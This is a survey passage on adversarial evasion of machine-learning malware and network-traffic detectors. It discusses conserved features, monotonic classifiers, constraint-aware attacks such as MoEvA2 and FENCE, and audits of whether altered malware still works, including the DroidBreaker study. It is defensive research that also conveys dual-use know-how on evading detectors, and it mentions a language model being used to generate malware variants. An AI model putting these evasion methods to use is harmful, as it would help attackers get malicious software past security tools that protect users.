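The two Twitter studies show how easily a transformation can be left out. The dollar-cost graph of Kulynych and colleagues had no way to change an account's age, so even an exact search of it could not have found an attack that used an older account. Kireev and colleagues assumed that an attacker could buy one on a darknet market. With no limit on spending, their greedy attack evaded detection for 87% of accounts, averaged over three classifiers, compared with 70% in the earlier graph. The data and classifiers also differed, so the older accounts may explain only part of the gap.

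## Feature-space models restricted by conserved features and domain rules

A defender who trains a detector on evasive examples needs many of them, and real objects are slow to make. EvadeML, Xu and colleagues' genetic-programming attack on PDF detectors, keeps 48 variants of a file in each of up to 20 generations and runs them in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. That can take 960 runs for one file, and the defender has to start again whenever the detector changes. Altering a feature vector, by contrast, takes almost no time. Many of the best methods for building robust classifiers also need the attack to be a mathematical operation on vectors, because they optimise the classifier against it directly.

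A feature-space model keeps these advantages and can still be realistic if it excludes changes that real objects cannot undergo. Some researchers freeze the features that the malicious function needs. Others write rules that link the values of several features, such as a total and an average.

### Conserved features

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested whether training against altered vectors protects a detector against altered files. The work appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019. Their feature-space attacker starts with a malicious vector x_M and looks for the vector x that minimises

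Q(x) = f(x) + λ c(x_M, x)

Here f is the detector's score, c is the squared distance between the two vectors and λ is the weight the attacker gives to that distance. In most of the experiments λ was 0.005. At that value, each feature flipped in the toy detector adds a penalty of 0.005, while every helpful flip lowers the score by at least 1. The attacker therefore makes all four helpful flips and ends at (0,0,1,1,0), with a score of −4.5. Any object with that vector would be harmless, because it lacks x1.

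Tong and colleagues define a conserved feature as one that an attacker cannot change unilaterally without compromising the malicious function. They add one constraint to the attack:

minimise Q(x), subject to x_i = x_{M,i} for every i in S

where S is the set of conserved features. If S contains only x1, the attacker's best vector in the toy example is (1,0,1,1,0), with a score of −2.5. No combination of A, B and C produces it, since A sets x5 along with x3. But it is closer to the best real result, −1.5, and it no longer describes something that has stopped being malware.

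An attacker in the example cannot evade a detector that flags every object with x1 and ignores all other features, because no transformation changes x1. But this detector would also flag every benign object that has x1.

Tong and colleagues tried the equivalent on PDF files. A detector using only eight conserved features withstood every EvadeML attack, and so did one that only checked for JavaScript. The JavaScript detector flagged 4% of benign files and missed 14% of malicious ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the eight-feature detector missed 11% of malicious files. They concluded that neither was practical. Conserved features are better used to restrict the simulated attacker during training, while the detector still uses all its features.

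### Finding them by editing files

The eight features came from SL2013, a detector whose 6,087 binary features each record whether a file contains a particular path through its internal tree of objects. To find them, Tong and colleagues edited known malware and watched whether it still worked:

1. They deleted each object from a malicious file in turn, rebuilt the file and ran it in the Cuckoo sandbox. If Cuckoo still detected a malware signature, the corresponding feature was not conserved.
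2. They replaced each remaining object with one from a benign file and ran the result again. If the signature survived the replacement, they dropped that feature too.
3. They merged the results from many files into a single set S, because a feature that one file needs may be dispensable in another. A feature left the set if it had proved dispensable in at least three times as many files as needed it. Any features that depended on it left as well.

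This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 of 961 for its successor Hidost, and 4 of 135 for a version of another detector, PDFRate. Several concern JavaScript or the action a file performs when it opens. Others concern ordinary parts of the file, such as its list of pages.

Sparse regularisation, a standard way to select important features, does not identify the conserved features. It penalises the total size of a classifier's weights, so the classifier keeps only the features that best separate malicious from benign training files. The malware fails without a list of pages, but this feature does not help separate the files because both kinds have one. A missing author name separates them quite well because malware writers rarely include one, although they could easily add it.

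When Tong and colleagues shrank a linear version of SL2013 to eight features, only three of the eight were conserved, and EvadeML evaded it easily. The classifier had to keep 510 features to include all the conserved ones, compared with 154 for Hidost and 83 for PDFRate.

The editing procedure's three-to-one rule can keep a feature in S even if it was dispensable in nearly three-quarters of the files tested. The model then forbids changes that are feasible for those files. It also forbids paired changes, such as removing a script from one place and adding it in another, although the definition of a conserved feature covers only changes made alone. Such an Ω does not meet Theorem 1's condition that it admit every feasible change, so the robustness of a detector trained this way has to be tested against real attacks.

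### Retraining on three kinds of attack

Tong and colleagues used the same adversarial-training loop throughout. They attacked a detector using malicious examples from the training data, added the resulting evasive examples to that data, and retrained the detector. They repeated this until the attack found no new evasive examples or a fixed number of rounds had passed.

They ran the loop with EvadeML, with the plain feature-space attack and with the attack that holds conserved features fixed. For EvadeML they used 40 malicious files. They then tested every detector by running EvadeML on 100 other files. The table shows the percentage of these files that failed to evade detection:

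| Detector | Features | Before retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on plain feature-space attack | Retrained with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | Structure, binary | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | Structure, binary | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R | Content, real-valued | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not defined |
| PDFRate-B | Content, binary | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

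PDFRate uses a file's content and metadata, such as its size and the number and position of certain keywords. PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero. Tong and colleagues defined conserved features for binary values only, so PDFRate-R has no entry in the last column.

For the two structure-based detectors, the plain feature-space attack was a poor substitute for the real attack. Holding seven or eight features fixed closed most or all of the gap, but the effect depended unpredictably on which features were chosen. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the ones that involve JavaScript, which an expert would probably choose, SL2013 rose to 100% but Hidost reached only 53%.

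The plain attack was already enough for the content-based detectors. Tong and colleagues conclude that the nature of the feature space matters a great deal, but they did not isolate the cause. The improvement from fixing so few features suggests that impossible deletions were a large part of the problem for SL2013 and Hidost. The simulated attacker could delete the paths that carry the script, so the detector was trained on vectors that no working malware has.

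The same deletions were possible in PDFRate-B, but they reduced its accuracy instead of its robustness. After plain retraining, PDFRate-B caught less malware at very low false-alarm rates, and holding the conserved features fixed removed most of that loss. The toy example shows how this can happen, since plain retraining adds (0,0,1,1,0) to the training data as malicious and the detector learns to flag objects that have only features typical of benign ones.

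The original PDFRate-B withstood every attack without retraining, which Tong and colleagues call a great surprise. Binary features may help because adding more copies of a keyword already in the file changes its count but not a zero-or-one value. Tong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Attacks the detectors had not seen

Tong and colleagues found that training detectors on EvadeML gave excellent protection against EvadeML but much less against five other attacks. One of these, MalGAN, trains a neural network to add features. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML failed to stop any MalGAN attempts, while those trained with conserved features held fixed stopped all of them.

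That comparison somewhat favours the feature-space approach, because MalGAN only produced vectors. Tong and colleagues count it as realizable because adding the corresponding objects to a PDF is not difficult. However, two attacks that built real files gave similar results. An improved version of the Mimicry attack, which makes malware resemble chosen benign files, largely evaded the PDFRate-R model trained on EvadeML, while the one trained on plain feature-space attacks remained robust. Reverse Mimicry, which puts a malicious script into a benign file, also evaded most of the detectors trained on EvadeML.

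Reverse Mimicry showed that whether a feature is conserved depends on what the detector records. SL2013 and Hidost record only common paths, and some of the altered files reached the script through other paths. Tong and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, structure-based detectors may be inherently difficult to harden.

They also wrote an attack that exploited a flaw in PDFRate's feature extraction, which caused it to miss crucial items. The detector using only conserved features caught none of these files. PDFRate-B retrained with those features held fixed still caught 98%, because it could rely on its other features.

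It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond PDF files. In the comparison of drift-adaptive malware detectors described earlier, feature-space training gave no consistent gain against the problem-space attack MalGuise. The main PDF result is also somewhat circular, because Cuckoo determined both which features were conserved and which EvadeML variants still counted as malware. The additional attacks are better evidence because some circumvented the conserved features altogether.

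### Monotonic classifiers

Tong and colleagues restrict the simulated attacker. The monotonic classifiers described earlier instead restrict the detector, so that raising a feature never helps the attacker. In Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, the restriction is that

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is higher in x than in x′.

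The guarantee is useful only if attackers find it hard to lower the features. Incer and colleagues therefore examined which way an attacker could easily change each of 13 categories of features from an earlier Windows malware detector. They removed features that were easy to change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept those that were easy to increase but not to decrease, such as the libraries a program imports.

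The researchers had to recode several features. They set the signature feature to 1 when a trusted company's signature is absent, because an attacker can strip the signature from a program but can hardly obtain one for malware. They merged the features for different packers, which are tools that conceal a program's code, because malware writers can easily switch packers. They also replaced counts of file operations with yes-or-no features, each indicating whether the count had reached a certain power of two.

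Incer and colleagues used data on 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. For their main comparison, they trained on earlier scans and tested on later ones. With a false alarm rate of about 1%, an ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of malware on average and the monotonic one detected 61.9%. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It combines two effects, because the monotonic classifier had only about half of the 200,000 features and was also restricted in how it could use them.

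The defender can recover much of this loss by running both classifiers and flagging anything that either one flags. One such combination detected 73% of malware at about the same false-alarm rate. The monotonic classifier detected 56%, which an attacker limited to the permitted changes could not hide. Only the ordinary classifier detected the other 17%, which could still be modified to evade it.

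Microsoft has described the same technique as a response to attackers who add clean features to malware, and it credits Incer and colleagues. It explains that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model.

Researchers have more recently tried to avoid the loss of accuracy. Gimenez and colleagues proved that any robust detector can take a monotonic form, and they used this result in ERDALT, a system that learns a new set of features together with a monotonic classifier that uses them. An analyst therefore does not have to sort the original features by hand.

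*More Is Never Less* (2026) presents MalSets, a detector that treats a program as a set of features and encodes each one with an unrestricted neural network. For each number in the encoding, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any feature produces. Adding a feature can raise this maximum but never lower it, so only the final stage of the classifier has to be monotonic. Summing the values instead would let benign features cancel out malicious ones. *More Is Never Less* reports that MalSets is as robust as earlier monotonic detectors and has state-of-the-art accuracy on unaltered programs.

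If that result holds up elsewhere, the 13-point loss came from the early designs and was avoidable. The guarantee still covers only additions, so it does not stop attacks such as DroidBreaker that also hide features.

### Rules as formulas and penalties

Freezing features and requiring monotonicity both constrain features one at a time, but in many domains the main obstacle is that features depend on one another. A loan application's monthly payment, for example, follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term.

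*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) defines a small language for such rules. An analyst builds expressions from constants, features, the features' original values and the four arithmetic operations. A rule can compare two expressions or require a value to be in a list, and rules can be combined with "and" and "or". The same attack software can then work on loans, network traffic or web addresses, whereas a problem-space attack needs new transformations for every domain.

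The software turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the vector obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | Sum of the two penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | Smaller of the two penalties |

The rule for loans is

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

where I is the monthly payment, L the amount, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months. The penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has a payment of $332.14. If the attacker reduces the loan to $8,000 and leaves the payment alone, the right-hand side falls to $265.71. The penalty is then 66.43, before any rescaling of the features.

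Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks on these penalties. C-PGD adapts projected gradient descent, the standard step-by-step attack on vectors. It looks for the change δ that maximises

loss(x + δ) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ω)

within a limit on the size of δ, where the sum runs over all rules ω. Some rules have penalties that are unsuitable for gradient descent, and a separate repair step deals with those. The other attack, MoEvA2, uses a genetic algorithm and treats evasion, distance and the total penalty as separate goals. It starts from copies of the original vector, which already obeys every rule.

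Combining the goals in one sum can fail to favour real vectors over impossible ones, as the toy detector shows. With x1 fixed, the missing rule is x3 = x5, whose penalty is |x3 − x5|. The impossible vector (1,0,1,1,0) has a score of −2.5 and a penalty of 1, for a total of −1.5. The best real vector, (1,0,1,1,1), has a score of −1.5 and no penalty, so its total is the same, and minimising the total does not favour it.

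Doubling the penalty's weight breaks the tie by raising the impossible vector's total to −0.5. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) addresses the choice of weight with augmented Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on the violations. Its method alternates between improving the attack and updating the weights, and can also search for a single change that works on many inputs.

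Simonetto and colleagues tested their attacks on two neural networks, one for loan applications and one for botnet traffic (traffic from computers under an attacker's control). The table shows the percentage of original examples for which each attack obeyed the rules, evaded the classifier, or did both with the same vector:

| Attack | Loans: obeys | Loans: evades | Loans: both | Botnet: obeys | Botnet: evades | Botnet: both |
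|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient attack | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Same, then a solver repairs the vector | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the botnet data, the ordinary attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero when its outputs had to satisfy the domain rules. Repairing its vectors afterwards made them valid but no longer evasive. C-PGD also failed, which Simonetto and colleagues attribute to the 360 rules, whose gradients can conflict. MoEvA2 succeeded every time on the same network, so testing only the first three attacks would have wrongly suggested that the rules made the classifier safe.

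MoEvA2 did less well against random forests, a kind of tree ensemble. Its success rate was 5.4% on botnet traffic, 31.9% on phishing addresses, 39.3% on Windows malware and 41.5% on loans.

Simonetto and colleagues also proposed adding rules as a defence. For pairs of important features, they added a new feature that records whether exactly one of the two is at or above its average. An altered vector must keep the new feature consistent with the pair. This cut MoEvA2's success rate from 97.5% to 80.4% on loans and from 100% to 0% on botnet traffic.

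The size of the second drop should be interpreted cautiously because the detector computes the new feature from the object itself, so anyone who alters a real object automatically satisfies the added rule. The defence may have made searching through vectors harder without removing the evasive objects.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attacks large pretrained models for tabular data with an adaptive version of C-PGD and with a combination of that attack and MoEvA2. Both attacks reuse the earlier translation of rules into penalties.

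### Updating dependent features together

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) avoids penalties by staying within the region that its rules permit. It defines a feature vector as feasible if some raw data exist, such as a log of network connections, from which the detector would compute exactly those values, typically as totals, averages, minima and maxima.

In FENCE, Chernikova and Oprea divide the dependent features into families. At each step, the attack finds the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes the family's representative feature and recalculates the others from it. For example, after raising the total number of connections, it updates the average. If the result is too far from the original vector, the attack halves the change until the result is close enough. FENCE supports ranges, ratios, sums and several combinations of these.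 The survey in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) places it among the attacks that handle the most types of constraint.

An attack that ignores feature families can produce impossible feature vectors. Chernikova and Oprea ran Carlini and Wagner's attack against a detector of malicious internet domains. One altered vector had a single computer making 233.56 connections, but an average of 59.94 connections per computer. This is impossible because the total and the average must be equal when there is only one computer.

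That attack evaded the detector 98% of the time, but the feature vectors it produced were infeasible. When Chernikova and Oprea corrected the dependent features afterwards, only 2 of 412 vectors still evaded the detector. FENCE kept the dependencies intact and had a 98.3% success rate. On botnet traffic its success rate reached 99%, and at moderate distances it added at most 12 connections.

Training the domain detector on FENCE's examples cut FENCE's success rate against it to 16.5%. Chernikova and Oprea did not test the retrained detector on altered traffic, and they could not have rebuilt the traffic because they had only the extracted features for this data set.

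### Rules learned from data

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, counts 14 studies whose authors wrote these rules by hand. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) is typical. Its filter for network data ensures, for example, that a connection marked as TCP is not also marked as UDP or ICMP. Experts can write such constraints for familiar formats, but they may overlook less obvious rules.

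In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned the rules from examples. They used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each rule that some real example breaks. Suppose the rules cover only x3 and x5 in the toy detector. The algorithm starts with four rules, each of which forbids one combination of the two values. If the data contain only objects with both features and objects with neither, it deletes the two rules that forbid those combinations. The remaining rules forbid one feature without the other, so x3 = x5.

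Sheatsley and colleagues call a set of rules sound if every vector it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid vector. Suppose a real object that never appeared in the data has x5 without x3. The rule x3 = x5 wrongly rejects it, so the rules are not complete. An analyst who relied on them could miss a real attack.

With the most detailed rules, the algorithm memorises its data and rejects anything new. Sheatsley and colleagues chose the most general rules instead, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. They still obtained 5,330 rules from 11 features of network traffic and 1,995 rules from 10 features of phishing pages. Some match expert knowledge, such as the rule that a rejected TCP connection carries no data. When they learned rules from the training data alone, 1.7% of the genuine network records in the test data violated them.

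The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. To keep it manageable, Sheatsley and colleagues cut the network data from 41 features to 11, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the vectors from an ordinary gradient attack broke the learned rules. When they used a solver to move these vectors back into the permitted region, the phishing classifier regained as much as 34% of its accuracy. They concluded that domain constraints make classifiers more robust. But they counted a vector as correctly classified if the solver could not repair it, and the solver failed on about 40% of the phishing vectors. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from the solver's limits.

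*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion. It combines the same kind of learned rules with an attack designed for tables, in which some features are categories and others are numbers on very different scales. The attack produced evasive vectors that obeyed the rules 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60% in the earlier work. MoEvA2's results also suggest that rules stop weak attacks but do less to protect classifiers against stronger ones.

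Ben-Tov and colleagues prefer another kind of rule, the denial constraint, which database researchers use to find errors. It lists conditions that cannot all hold at once. In the toy example, one constraint would forbid x3 = 1 together with x5 = 0. Their mining software tolerates a few exceptions in the data, so one corrupt record does not eliminate a useful rule, whereas Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule after a single violation. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests, denial constraints balanced soundness and completeness better.

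Generative models are another way to learn what valid data look like, by approximating the overall distribution without explicit rules. The results have been poor so far. The 2025 review cites a finding that up to 99% of samples from such models violated feasibility constraints.

### Vectors that obey every rule

A vector can satisfy every stated rule and still correspond to no object. In the domain example from FENCE, Chernikova and Oprea list values that would make the vector consistent, but the average and the total both equal 233.56, and a log can't contain a fraction of a connection. Another of their vectors obeys all the dependencies but raises a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and note that an analyst can freeze that feature.

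Adding a rule fixes each known case, but no one can be sure the list of rules is complete. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. It sorts features by how much control the attacker has over them and limits the changes accordingly, which it calls a necessary but not sufficient condition for a realizable attack. The method does not ensure that integer features stay integers, that related features stay consistent, or that the traffic is still malicious.

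How much impossible vectors matter depends on the analyst's goal. They do not invalidate a proof of robustness based on Theorem 1, as long as the rules admit every feasible vector. The defender may lose some accuracy by guarding against attacks that cannot happen, but this does not create a security hole.

Retraining offers no such proof, so the evidence has to come from real attacks, as it did in Tong and colleagues' work on PDF files. Their restricted attacker still produced impossible feature vectors, like (1,0,1,1,0) in the toy example, but detectors trained on them detected most of the real attack files.

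The objection is strongest against a reported attack success rate. MoEvA2's 39.3% on Windows malware is the share of vectors that evaded the classifier and obeyed seven rules about relationships between features, with 88 other features frozen. Nobody knows how many of those vectors correspond to actual programs, because Simonetto and colleagues did not rebuild the programs. They present this as an advantage, since their method checks feasibility without that step.

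Ben-Tov and colleagues tried turning feature vectors into actual phishing pages. They were more successful with vectors that obeyed their denial constraints than with vectors from earlier methods. Better rules can therefore bring a feature-space attack closer to a realizable one.

Even if a feature vector corresponds to a real object, that object may no longer work as intended. Sheatsley and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping each feature of an attack within the range observed for that type of attack. For example, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server has to keep a high packet rate. This rules out some obvious failures, but a connection can stay within all these ranges and still not carry out the attack.

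## What shows that an altered object still behaves as before

A program that gets past a detector may no longer work, so the analyst needs separate evidence that it still does its job. No method can provide that evidence for every program, so each framework relies on a substitute, either a set of tests or an argument that the changes are harmless. Weak substitutes can be misleading. In a 2026 audit of Android attacks, 100 apps from one attack passed the usual basic tests, but none of the 50 that the auditors then ran worked properly.

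### Why no general test exists

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program P ever finishes running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Given a malicious program z, one can build a second program that first runs P silently and then does everything z does. If P finishes, the second program behaves like z, apart from a delay. If P runs forever, the second program never reaches the malicious part. Comparing the two programs would therefore reveal whether P finishes. *Tarallo* gives this impossibility as its reason for relying on design and testing instead of a formal proof.

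An analyst can prove that some changes, such as renaming a local variable throughout a program, preserve the program's behavior. Testing can prove that two programs differ if it finds one input that produces different outputs, but no number of matching runs proves that they will always match.

To deal with this gap, Pierazzi and colleagues rely on the test suite Υ, Demetrio and colleagues on the design of the manipulation function, and Kulynych and colleagues on the analyst who draws the transformation graph.

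### Arguments from construction

If each permitted change preserves behaviour, any sequence of them does too. This argument from construction covers untested inputs, and the analyst doesn't have to run every altered object. It fails if a change affects behaviour in a way its designer missed, if the software applies the change incorrectly, or if the original program violates an assumption the change relies on.

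Quiring and colleagues give an example of the first problem. One of their 36 rewriting rules replaces a C++ string, which can grow as needed, with a fixed-size array. In their example the array holds 1,000 characters, so a longer input would overflow it. They acknowledge that the two versions are not strictly equivalent. Yet every rewritten program in their experiments gave the same output as the original on the programming contest's test file, which evidently contained nothing that exposed the difference.

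*MAB-Malware* (2020) examined Gym-Malware, an earlier toolkit for modifying Windows malware, and found that most of its modifications broke 63.24% of the rewritten samples. The library that wrote the new files sometimes made other, unnecessary changes, so even a harmless edit could break the program.

Real malware also breaks rules that ordinary programs follow. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced the MalGuise attack on Windows detectors, found that roughly 9% of its evasive programs no longer behaved like the originals. Manual inspection revealed two main causes. Some malware kept data outside the standard program format, and some contained junk code that ignored the usual conventions for function calls. MalGuise followed the Windows specifications, which these programs violated. Two years later, *PhantomCall* reported that data outside the standard format was still the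 main cause of failure against two of its three target detectors.

### Comparing two runs

Testing can catch such errors, but the analyst has to decide how similar two runs must be. Malware may behave differently from run to run because of network conditions, timing or random choices in its code. If the test required identical records, an unaltered program could fail when compared with itself.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* allows for this by measuring normal variation first. It records the sequence of API calls that a program makes in a sandbox and computes the distance between two sequences a and b as

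d(a, b) = Lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Lev(a, b) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns a into b, and |a| is the length of a. The researchers ran every original program twice and calculated the distance between the two runs. They set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of these distances, and an altered program passed if its distance from the original was below the threshold.

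Between 91.7% and 93.5% of MalGuise's programs passed, depending on the detector and its settings, compared with between 39.2% and 50.8% for a rival attack. About 0.5% of unaltered programs would fail by this standard, so normal variation is unlikely to explain most of MalGuise's failures.

*PhantomCall* used the same procedure on 1,706 evasive programs, and 147 failed. Of these, 64 behaved too differently and 83 made fewer than 20 calls, although their originals had made at least 20 in both runs. *PhantomCall* describes the threshold as calibrated to each program's own variability, but its formula sets one threshold for a whole group. A program that normally behaves consistently could therefore change considerably and still pass if others in its group vary a lot.

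The method of comparison matters as much as the threshold. Suppose that the malicious program from the toy example reads a file, connects to a server and sends the file, and that the test records only the names of the calls:

| Calls made by the altered program | All original calls present? | All present in the original order? | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| read, connect, send, write | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
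| connect, send, read | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| read, connect | No | No | 0.33 |
| read, connect, send (to the wrong server) | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The last program is useless to the attacker but gets a perfect result, because the test does not check where the data goes. The distance is also nearly the same for the first program, which probably still works, and the third, which never sends the file.

*LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to generate malware variants. A variant passed if it kept more than 96% of the original's calls in order, even if it added others. If the original made 100 calls, a variant could lose three and still pass, even if one of those three sent the stolen data.

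*Tarallo* ran each program five times before the attack and five times after it. It listed the calls, with their parameters, that appeared in every run of the original, and checked whether each also appeared in at least one run of the altered version. In 89% of cases, they all did. *Tarallo* calls this a lower bound, since some of the differences may be normal variation. But the true rate could also be lower, because a call passed the test even if it was missing from four of the five altered runs.

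Android researchers have often used simpler tests. *PAD* (2023) used Monkey, a tool that taps and swipes at random, and counted an app as preserved if it showed the same activities as the original. In one data set 65 of 89 apps passed, and in another 58 of 84. *DMLDroid* (2025) also used Monkey and compared the apps' behaviour logs. Random taps may never reach the malicious code, and much malicious behaviour runs in the background regardless of what the user taps.

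Two programs can also match because neither does anything. Some malware detects that it is in a test environment and stays inactive, so a broken copy may look the same as the original. *PhantomCall* avoided most such cases by testing only programs whose originals made at least 20 calls in both runs, so its results provide little evidence about malware that makes fewer calls.

### The DroidBreaker audit

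Scano and colleagues examined ten earlier Android attacks to see how their designers had checked that the altered apps still worked. Some had checked only that the app could be rebuilt, while most had also installed it. A few had run the app and looked at its logs. None had systematically compared the API calls of the original and altered apps or released their test code.

The DroidBreaker paper applied progressively stricter tests to its own attack and three earlier ones. The functional rate is the share of altered apps that pass a given test.

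1. The basic or "smoke" test checks whether the app can be rebuilt and installed.
2. The log test runs the app and looks for fatal errors, or for messages showing that code meant to stay inactive has run.
3. The trace test checks whether the API functions recorded while the original ran also appear while the altered app runs.

For each attack, Scano and colleagues gave 100 apps the basic test and ran a random sample of 50. They ran each original and its altered version for four minutes, using a phone with Android 11 rather than an emulator because some malware can recognise an emulator. A tool explored the screens of both versions in the same systematic way, and the traces covered security-relevant functions such as storage and networking.

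| Attack | Passed basic test | Passed log test | Passed trace test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

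Against Drebin (first row), the 2020 attack by Pierazzi and colleagues had a perfect score on the basic test after one repair, although none of the apps that Scano and colleagues ran worked. After the second repair, all 50 ran without fatal errors, but many no longer made all the calls that the originals made. The number that passed this last test is 32 in the paper's table and 38 in its text.

Pierazzi and colleagues argued that the added code could not affect the malware because, by design, it never ran. Scano and colleagues reported that it could still influence how the rest of the app ran. If Scano and colleagues are right, the earlier argument was wrong for a substantial share of apps, even with working software.

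*Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020), which introduced ADE, had already included a small check that found problems. In one group of eight altered apps, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. Scano and colleagues could not get ADE to produce any valid app from their own data, so they tested apps its developers had released. The 8 of 50 result therefore applies to that collection and may not match what ADE would achieve on the newer apps.

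### The effect on success rates

The black-box experiments mainly compared DroidBreaker with AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack designed for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. Scano and colleagues multiplied each attack's evasion rate by its functional rate, which was 56% for AdvDroidZero and 92% for DroidBreaker. The table shows the results on their older data set when each attack could query the detector up to 40 times. APIGraph and MaMaDroid are two other Android malware detectors.

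| Detector | AdvDroidZero, evades | AdvDroidZero, adjusted | DroidBreaker, evades | DroidBreaker, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 84% | 48% | 94% | 86% |
| Sec-SVM | 89% | 51% | 96% | 88% |
| APIGraph | 70% | 40% | 95% | 87% |
| MaMaDroid | 93% | 53% | 100% | 92% |

For AdvDroidZero on Drebin, the paper prints 48%, but 84% × 56% is 47%. This difference is small compared with the effect of the adjustment, which increases DroidBreaker's lead on Drebin from 10 percentage points to 38.

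Multiplying the rates assumes that evading the detector and continuing to work are independent. They may not be, since an app that is hard to disguise needs more changes, and each change could break it. If 84% of the apps evade the detector and 56% still work, then without assuming independence we can only conclude that between 40% and 56% do both. For DroidBreaker on Drebin, the range is 86% to 92%. The ranges don't overlap, so DroidBreaker leads whether or not the two outcomes are independent.

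Scano and colleagues averaged the functional rates across detectors and data sets, so the rates may not apply to each detector and data set. AdvDroidZero modified an average of 3,817 components per app on the older data set and 9,317 on the newer one, so its functional rate may well differ between the two. It is also unclear whether the 50 apps came from all 100 in the sample or only from the 66 that passed the basic test. If they came only from the 66, the functional rate for all 100 would be lower than 56%.

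*PhantomCall* and *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* test behaviour only in programs that have already evaded the detector, so they don't have to assume that evasion and preserved behaviour are independent. Multiplying the evasion rate by the share of tested programs that still behave as before gives the share of all programs that do both, as long as the tested programs are representative of those that evaded.

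### How much weight the audit can bear

Scano and colleagues designed both the test and the attack that did best on it, so they had an obvious interest in the result. To their credit, they counted all four of DroidBreaker's failures against it, although they had good explanations for them. Two apps broke even when the researchers took them apart and rebuilt them without changes, and the tracing software could not fully record the other two. Similar problems could have affected the other attacks, but the paper does not report checking each of their failures in as much detail.

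The trace test checks for missing functions but not for new ones, so an altered app could pass by making all the original calls and then do something that ruins the attack. Because the test requires only that each function appear, it would wrongly accept the second and fourth programs in the toy table. It may also wrongly reject an app that skips a call for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Only 4 of DroidBreaker's 50 apps failed under the same conditions, so random variation probably does not explain most of AdvDroidZero's 22 failures in 50. The 95% confidence intervals for the pass rates are roughly 81% to 97% for DroidBreaker and 42% to 69% for AdvDroidZero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

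The results for the 2020 attack are harder to interpret. Scano and colleagues found that its success depended heavily on the versions of several Android development tools, and they tried various combinations after contacting the original authors. In 2020, the code built most of the apps, and Pierazzi and colleagues reported that those apps started on an emulator. The later failures show that the published code was unreliable in a newer setting, but some of the 2020 apps may have worked at the time. The result after both repairs is a fairer test of the method itself, and at least 12 of the 50 apps still failed.

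### What a stronger test would need

A stronger test would first confirm that the original app does something malicious under observation, such as contacting its server. It would then run the original, a copy rebuilt without changes, and the altered app several times each. Repeated runs of the original would measure normal variation, and the unchanged copy would show whether the rebuilding tools cause damage. Scano and colleagues used such a copy to explain two of DroidBreaker's failures, but they do not report using one for every app.

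The comparison would cover the order of calls, the data passed to them and any new behaviour, with a tolerance set separately for each program. Testers would also need longer runs and a range of inputs, and would have to report how much of the program ran. Four minutes is too short for malware that waits before acting. *Tarallo* allowed five minutes and simulated some user actions, but reports that some programs still showed only limited behaviour.

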